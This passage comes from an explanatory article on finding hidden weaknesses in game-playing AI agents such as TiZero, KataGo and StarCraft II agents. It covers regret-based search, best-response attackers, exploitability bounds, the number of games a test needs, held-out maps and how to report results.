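All these attackers had to play a game from the start, so they could miss hard-to-reach positions that the agent would play badly. A method called MADRID searches the positions directly. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used it to look for mistakes by TiZero, an agent trained to play a football video game.

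The method divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. It also uses several reference policies, which are other agents that can play the same game. For each cell and each reference policy, it stores the situation in which TiZero looks worst by comparison. In each round, it takes a stored situation, changes it slightly, and estimates TiZero's regret:

$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{reference}} - V_{\text{TiZero}}.$$

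The two values are the expected results for the reference policy and TiZero from that situation. The new situation replaces the one stored in its cell if the new one has higher regret.

Regret separates mistakes from positions that are simply bad. If both TiZero and the reference policy would probably concede from a position, the regret is near zero. If the reference policy would score and TiZero wouldn't, TiZero has missed something another agent could do. One of Samvelyan's examples involves the offside rule.

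MADRID also records many different failures. An ordinary attacker usually converges on the first plan that wins reliably, as the attackers against KataGo did with the ring. MADRID fills each cell separately, so it still searches near one goal after finding a severe mistake near the other. In StarCraft, each cell could represent a combination of map, matchup and army position, and the stored situations would show whether a weakness appeared in more than one setting.

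The method can't find a blind spot that all the reference policies share, because it produces no regret. Some weaknesses the method does find may also involve situations that never arise in a real match. For example, an agent may respond terribly to ten Zerglings behind its workers at the two-minute mark, but that hardly matters if no opponent can get them there by then.

### Would a blind spot survive a new map or race?

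No published experiment has found a weakness in a StarCraft agent and then tested the same agent on other maps or in other matchups. The weakness could carry over even if the attacker trained to exploit it does not. That attacker might fail on a new map because its timing is wrong, while a new attacker trained on that map finds the same weakness. In Go, the original attacker failed against some defended programs, but new attackers soon found other versions of the ring attack.

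A blind spot may come from never having faced a certain kind of attack in training, which would leave the agent unprepared for that attack wherever it plays. For example, transports can fly over most obstacles, so an agent that handles them as badly as the AlphaStar prototype did against MaNa will probably do so on other maps too. A single network that plays all three races, like Pluto's, could also carry the weakness from one race to another.

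There are also good reasons to expect that an attack won't carry over to other maps and matchups. An attacker has to lead the agent into the right position, which can depend on distances, ramps and exactly when a unit appears. In the robot games, changing only the opponent weakened most of the attacks, and a change of race is more disruptive. An attacker that changes race loses the units it was using, and an agent that changes race may run on entirely different weights, as AlphaStar did.

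Testing only whether an attacker still wins on a new map could also be misleading. DeepMind's single-map agents played worse on unfamiliar maps, so the attacker might keep winning because the agent was weaker there overall, even if the original blind spot no longer mattered. Researchers would need to check whether ordinary opponents also won more often on the new map.

An agent's blind spot seems more likely to persist after a change of map than after a change of race, because a new map changes neither the agent's weights nor the attacker's units.

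## Testing a game-playing system for hidden weaknesses

An agent that wins 73.5% of its games in 20 settings and none in the 21st averages 70%, the same as an agent that wins 70% in every setting. A developer who sees only the average can't tell them apart.

### What each measure misses

Averaging scores over just two maps can also hide a weakness on one of them. The 2026 IEEE WCCI *MicroRTS LLM Competition* tests language models on MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game, and ranks them by their average score on an 8×8 map and a 16×16 map. A model that scored 100 on the small map and 40 on the large one would tie with a model that scored 70 on both. The organisers also publish the score for each map, so readers can see such gaps. But all entrants play the same six reference programs, three of which have names ending in "Rush", so even the separate scores depend heavily on how well a model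 handles rushes.

When there are few games per setting, reporting the lowest result instead of the average can make an agent look weaker than it is. Suppose an agent's true win rate is 70% in all 21 settings, and testers play 20 games in each. By chance, the lowest of the 21 results will be only about 50% on average. Testers should therefore play new games in the setting that looked worst and use only those to estimate the agent's win rate there.

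| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Rating, such as Elo | One opponent or setting in which the agent nearly always loses |
| Average win rate | The same, and it also changes with the mix of opponents |
| Win rate in the worst setting | Plans that none of the test opponents used |
| Estimated exploitability | Weaknesses that the search failed to find, and how likely real opponents are to use the ones it found |

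### Training a best response

Nobody can compute an agent's exploitability exactly in StarCraft. Timbers and colleagues estimate it in other games by training an attacker against a frozen copy of the agent, much as Guo and colleagues did in StarCraft II.

Their method, ISMCTS-BR, adds a search through possible moves. Before each move, the attacker simulates many continuations of the game. It starts each simulation by filling in what it can't see, sampling a hidden state $h$ that fits its observations $s$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hidden state:

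$$\Pr(h \mid s) = \frac{\Pr(h)\Pr(s \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} \Pr(h')\Pr(s \mid h')}.$$

Suppose an agent rushes in half its games and expands in the other half. It sends an early scout in 80% of its rush games and 20% of its expansion games. An attacker that sees the scout should assume a rush in 80% of its simulations.

The attacker then simulates play from the sampled state. It favours promising moves for itself but still tries others, and it uses the frozen agent's policy to predict the replies. When it reaches a position it hasn't searched before, a neural network estimates the result. After the last simulation, the attacker chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. Training over many games improves the network's estimates, which makes later searches better.

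Timbers and colleagues tested the method in games small enough to calculate the exact answer. Against players close to a Nash equilibrium in small games with hidden information, the attacker won about 95% or more of what a perfect best response would have won. They also compared two Leduc poker players with almost the same exploitability. The attacker took longer to learn to beat the one that played sensibly but imperfectly than the one that always folded. The attacker's learning curve therefore shows how hard a weakness is to find, which the final exploitability estimate leaves out.

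### Why a failed search proves little

Timbers and colleagues used the method to test two Go programs that learned by self-play. One won only 23.25% of its games against the other, which corresponds to a rating 207 points lower. But the attacker won about 20% of its games against this weaker program and about 40% against the stronger one. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the weaker program was less exploitable, so a developer who compared only head-to-head results could choose the more exploitable program.

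That conclusion is less secure than it looks. A copy of either program would win half its games against the original, averaged over both colours, so neither attacker was close to a best response. The researchers then trained the attacker in stages, starting against a version of the Go program that ran one simulation per move and working up to the full 800. After this training, the attacker won about 90% of its games. The Go programs were no weaker than before, but the attacker found weaknesses that the earlier search had missed.

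For any attacker $\hat t$ that a search finds, the exploitability of a strategy $s$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon(s) \ge v^* - p(s, \hat t).$$

If the value of the game $v^*$ is 0.5, an attacker that wins 90% of games proves an exploitability of at least 0.4. An attacker that wins 20% gives a lower bound of −0.3, which is useless because exploitability is never negative.

A more general search doesn't always find a larger weakness. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, describes local best response, a method that needs little computation. It looks one action ahead and assumes that both players then check or call until the end of the hand. Timbers and colleagues compare their own results with this method's published results against Slumbot, a strong poker program. Local best response won 0.5 to 0.8 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand when it could bet in every round,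 but about 4 when it had to check or call in the first two rounds. Their more general search, ISMCTS-BR, won about 1.3 against a reconstruction of Slumbot. The best lower bound on how much Slumbot can lose therefore came from a simple method with a well-chosen restriction. Testers should try several kinds of search and report the most successful.

StarCraft testers can't use ISMCTS-BR as it stands, because the attacker has to list every hidden state that fits its observations, and an opponent could have any number of armies and buildings in the fog. Timbers and colleagues suggest sampling possible hidden states from a learned model instead. Until somebody makes that work, the practical choice is an attacker that learns without search, like the ones researchers have already used against StarCraft II agents.

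### Freezing the agent and searching for exploits

Testers should start with a frozen copy of the agent and fix the game version, the maps, and the limits on each player's speed and view. Some agents, such as Pluto, choose openings based on past results. Testers should attack such an agent both with its records frozen and with its learning switched on, because a plan that wins 30 games and then stops working is a smaller problem than one that keeps winning.

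Testers should then train one attacker in each setting and another across all of them. The attacker trained across all settings is rewarded for its average result, so it may learn a plan that wins 60% of games in every setting and miss one that wins every game on a single map. Separate attackers can find the narrow plan, but their training doesn't reward plans that also work elsewhere. Both kinds need several starting points, including networks that imitate particular human strategies.

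The test campaign should vary maps and opponents together. Samvelyan did this in MAESTRO, a training method that keeps a population of opponents and stores the environments where the agent does worst against each one. In both games he tried, laser tag and car racing, the hardest pair of opponent and environment differed from the pair made up of the opponent and the environment that were each hardest on average.

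| Agent's loss rate | Map A | Map B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a rush | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Against an air attack | 15% | 70% | 42.5% |
| Against a late attack | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 40% | 38% | |

On average, the rush is the hardest plan for the agent to beat, and Map A is its hardest map. A tester who tried only the rush on Map A would find a 45% loss rate and miss the air attack on Map B, which beats the agent in 70% of games.

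### Charting where each exploit works

Once an attacker wins reliably in one setting, testers should try it in all the others, first unchanged and then with a little extra training in each. If it loses at first but soon learns to win, with much less training than a new attacker needs there, the agent probably has the same weakness in both settings and only details such as timing have changed.

A change of race is harder to test because the attacker can no longer build the same units. Testers have to adapt the plan, for example by replacing invisible Dark Templar with another race's invisible units, and then retrain the attacker. They should also play the agent against ordinary opponents in each new setting to check whether it is simply weaker there.

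The pattern of wins then suggests a cause.

| Where the exploit wins | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Only on its original map | Distance or terrain | Lengthen the path or change the ramp |
| On every map, but in one matchup | The units of those two races | Have a stronger player defend with the same units |
| In every matchup, but only against this agent | A gap in the agent's training | Look for games in which the agent met a similar plan |
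| In every matchup and against unrelated agents | Unit control, an engine fault or a broken strategy | Give both players the same interface and inspect the engine |

Only an exploit in the last row could be a strategy that wins on every map and in every matchup. If one seems to beat a copy of itself more than half the time in a mirror matchup, the test has an error.

### How many games a test needs

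Suppose testers want to know whether an agent that breaks even in most settings falls to 30% in one of them. The usual formula for the number of games is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

Here $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.3$. The values $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$ give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real drop to 30%. The result is 46.6, which rounds up to 47 games per setting, or 987 games for 21 settings.

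If testers check 21 settings separately, an agent that breaks even everywhere has a 66% chance of being wrongly flagged as weak in at least one. Testers can reduce this chance to about 5% by requiring stronger evidence in each setting, but they then need 91 games per setting, or 1,911 in total. They can usually play fewer games by starting with 47 in every setting, then playing 91 new ones in any setting that looks weak. If the agent has no weak setting, the first round produces about one false alarm on average, so the whole test takes roughly 1,080 games.

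Small advantages take many more games to confirm. By the same formula, showing that a strategy with a true win rate of 55% wins more than half its games takes 783 games in one setting, or about 16,400 in 21 settings. At 11 minutes a game in real time, playing all 21 settings would take 30 hours on 100 machines. Anyone who claims to have found a broken strategy with a narrow edge therefore needs far more games than StarCraft papers usually report.

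Testers can also miscalculate what a perfect record means. If an agent loses none of 100 games, its true loss rate is below about 3%, at the 95% confidence level, because an agent with a higher loss rate would probably have lost at least once:

$$(1-q)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.03.$$

But this limit applies only to opponents like those in the sample. If one opponent in 1,000 knows a winning exploit, a random sample of 100 has a less than 10% chance of including one who does. Only a search for exploits, or a person who already knows one, is likely to reveal the weakness.

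The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. Two programs that always make the same choices will repeat the same game, so 100 games between them provide no more information than one. More often, games against the same opponent are only partly alike. If 10 opponents play 10 games each, and results against the same opponent have a correlation of 0.5, then the 100 games contain about as much information as 18 independent ones. A system that won all 100 could still have a loss rate of about 15%.

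### Holding out maps and opponents

Attackers and developers both adapt to the settings they use, so testers should set aside some maps and opponents before training begins. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) compares methods in which a language model repeatedly improves a strategy for an adversarial game. One method, ShinkaEvolve, won 78% of games against five opponents from its training but only 34% against five new ones. Another, FAMOU, won 74% against the familiar opponents. It also won more than 70% against eight of the ten opponents overall, at least three of them new, so it must have done better than ShinkaEvolve against the new ones. Testers who used only the familiar opponents would have ranked ShinkaEvolve above FAMOU.

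Recent StarCraft II work mostly uses milder held-out tests. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, tested EpicStar, an agent that uses a language model and a memory of successful games. The memory came from five wins by a rule-based program, and the tests used two maps that the program had not played on. On each map, EpicStar played four games against each of the built-in AI's five styles of play, including rushes and air attacks, for a total of 40 games per difficulty level.

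At Level 6, EpicStar won 30% of its games with one language model. It won 37.5% against opponents that build a powerful late army, but only 12.5% against rushes and 12.5% against timing attacks, which strike at a planned moment. These percentages correspond to three wins in eight games and one win in eight. An agent with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at most one game in eight about a quarter of the time, so the apparent weakness against early attacks may be due to chance. The tests also used only new maps, so they don't measure how much weaker EpicStar is on new maps than on familiar ones.

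Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, tested an agent that proposes an action, uses a trained model to predict the situation five seconds later, and then decides whether to change the action. The prediction model learned from games against the built-in AI at Levels 6 and 7, on one map and in one matchup, Terran against Terran. The larger version of the agent won 50% of 20 games at Level 7, 40% at Level 6 and 50% at Level 5, which the prediction model had not trained on.

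Level 5 is a new opponent only in a narrow sense, because it is an easier setting of the same program. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model's predictions, but not its wins, on an unfamiliar map. It still predicted the agent's own economy and army well but predicted enemy positions poorly. They state that their tests don't cover StarCraft's full range of maps and matchups, and they describe AlphaStar's ability to handle conditions unlike its training as unverified.

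*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combines two models. GPT-6 Astra makes longer plans, and a fast model called JEV picks actions from a list. The agent won all four of its Protoss games against the built-in Zerg AI at Levels 5 to 7, the strongest levels at which the AI doesn't cheat. It then lost its only game at Level 8, where the AI gets extra vision. All five games were on one map. An agent that wins 47% of its games would win four in a row about 5% of the time, and Ma and colleagues say the sample is too small to estimate a win rate.

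The small battles covered 35 maps, with three attempts on each. The combined agent destroyed an average of 37.7% of enemy units, compared with 16.5% for JEV alone. It won only 7 of 105 battles, and those wins came on six maps. It did worse than JEV alone on three maps, including one where it destroyed 78% of enemy units and JEV alone had destroyed all of them. The three attempts on each map shared a single plan, so they are less informative than three independent attempts would be.

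Other projects offer more opponents or races, but an agent may already have trained on the ones used in the test. *AVA* (2025) gives each of its StarCraft II scenarios three scripted opponents, which favour rushing, defending or building an economy, and picks one at random. An agent therefore can't prepare for just one opponent, but it can still learn how each one plays by practising against all three. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes a benchmark that supports all three races and games between agents, unlike the three earlier benchmarks it lists. Testers could use it to try an exploit in every matchup, provided they also set aside maps for testing. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) used a single ladder map for all its evaluations.

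A stronger test would hold back both maps and opponents from training. For example, developers could train an agent on seven maps and reserve three for testing. They could also reserve opponents from outside their own project, such as scripted bots and agents that other teams trained. They would then compare the agent's results against familiar and new opponents, on both familiar and new maps. If the agent did worse only against new opponents on new maps, that would suggest a weakness that depends on both the map and the opponent.

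### Human attackers and the test set-up

People can think of plans that automated attackers never try, so testers should give strong players the agent's replays, a private copy to practise against, and a reward for finding a plan that wins repeatedly. Each professional played twenty games against ROA-Star, which may be enough to spot one of the agent's habits but not to develop a reliable counter to it.

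Judging from JEV-Star's logs, an obvious test is for a human to attack it at about five minutes. In all four wins, it built up its economy and ordered its first Immortal between 5:30 and 5:48. It never attacked before 7:22. In the loss at Level 8, its army at five minutes was worth 900 resources, compared with 1,525 for its opponent's. A person could also test whether the early attack works on larger maps.

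Testers should separately audit the engine, the reward and the rules of the test for faults. They can score the agent by wins alone, repeat suspicious games on another engine version, and watch the longest and shortest games for odd behaviour. They also need to check how the program decides who has won. Ma and colleagues note that a team in their small battles can win by destroying every enemy unit that can attack, even if enemy support units survive. An attacker might learn to exploit this rule, although doing so would be useless in a full game.

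Timing can matter as much as the rules. *Orak* (2025), a set of video-game tests for language models, pauses StarCraft II while the model computes its next action. Zhang and colleagues also pause the game, and the smaller version of their agent takes about 12 seconds per decision. In JEV-Star's full games, play continues while the models are computing, and JEV's median response time is 0.42 seconds. An agent that beats a rush with the game paused might lose to the same rush in real time, so testers should replay each exploit at the speed people will use with the agent.

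### Retraining and reporting

Developers can then train the agent against the exploits and repeat the campaign. They should keep every earlier attacker to check that the agent can still stop them. They need new attackers too, since some of the strengthened Go programs stopped the original attack but lost to new ones. If developers use results from the held-out maps to fix the agent, those maps become part of its training, so the next test needs different ones.

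A failure to find exploits is informative only if readers know how hard the testers looked. A report should give the number of attackers, including those that failed, and state how long each trained, where it started and what information it had about the agent. Timbers and colleagues report using 100,000 learning steps per experiment and about 128 specialised chips to play the games. Their Go results suggest that reports should also include learning curves, because an attacker that is still improving when training stops might have succeeded with more time.

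Papers don't always use the same name for the same level of the built-in AI. Zhang and colleagues call Level 7 "VeryHard", while *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* uses that name for Level 6 and calls Level 7 "Élite". Reports should give the level number as well as the name, or readers may think that two agents beat different opponents.

### Cost, realism and endless patching

A full campaign may not require a large company's budget, because an attacker only has to beat one frozen agent and doesn't need to learn to play well against everybody else. For training agents to play well against many opponents, Bairamian and colleagues report that AlphaStar used about 500,000 processor cores and 3,000 graphics chips, and that Tencent's smaller league used about 13,000 cores and 144 chips.

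AlphaStar's 12 agents trained for 44 days, a total of 528 agent-days. At the same pace, training one attacker for each of 21 settings and one across all of them would take 22 agent-days if each trained for a day, or roughly 4% of that total. Training each attacker for ten days would raise the share to about 42%. Testers with less money can begin with short searches in every setting and continue only the most promising, though they risk abandoning attackers that would improve late.

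Agents that rely on hosted language models also incur a fee for every game. Ma and colleagues estimate the fee at $3.71 for JEV-Star, so one round of testing in 21 settings, a total of 987 games, would cost about $3,700. This doesn't include training any attackers.

A more serious objection is that real opponents don't have a private copy of the agent and millions of practice games. Timbers and colleagues accept that head-to-head results may matter more when opponents have little access. The sensible response is to test attackers with different levels of access. One could have 20 games and no replays, another could have replays and unlimited games, and a third could also use the agent's weights. If only the attacker with the weights succeeds, a developer who keeps them secret faces less risk, unless a person can learn the winning plan by watching and carry it out by hand, as happened with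 KataGo.

Each repair could also be followed by a new exploit, so retraining might never end. An unexploitable strategy exists in theory, but nobody could verify that a StarCraft agent had found one. Developers can still measure whether repairs help by recording how much training each new attacker needs to find an exploit. If successive attackers need one day, then five, then thirty, the agent is probably becoming harder to beat. If each needs only a day, the repairs are probably stopping particular attacks without fixing the weakness that makes them possible.
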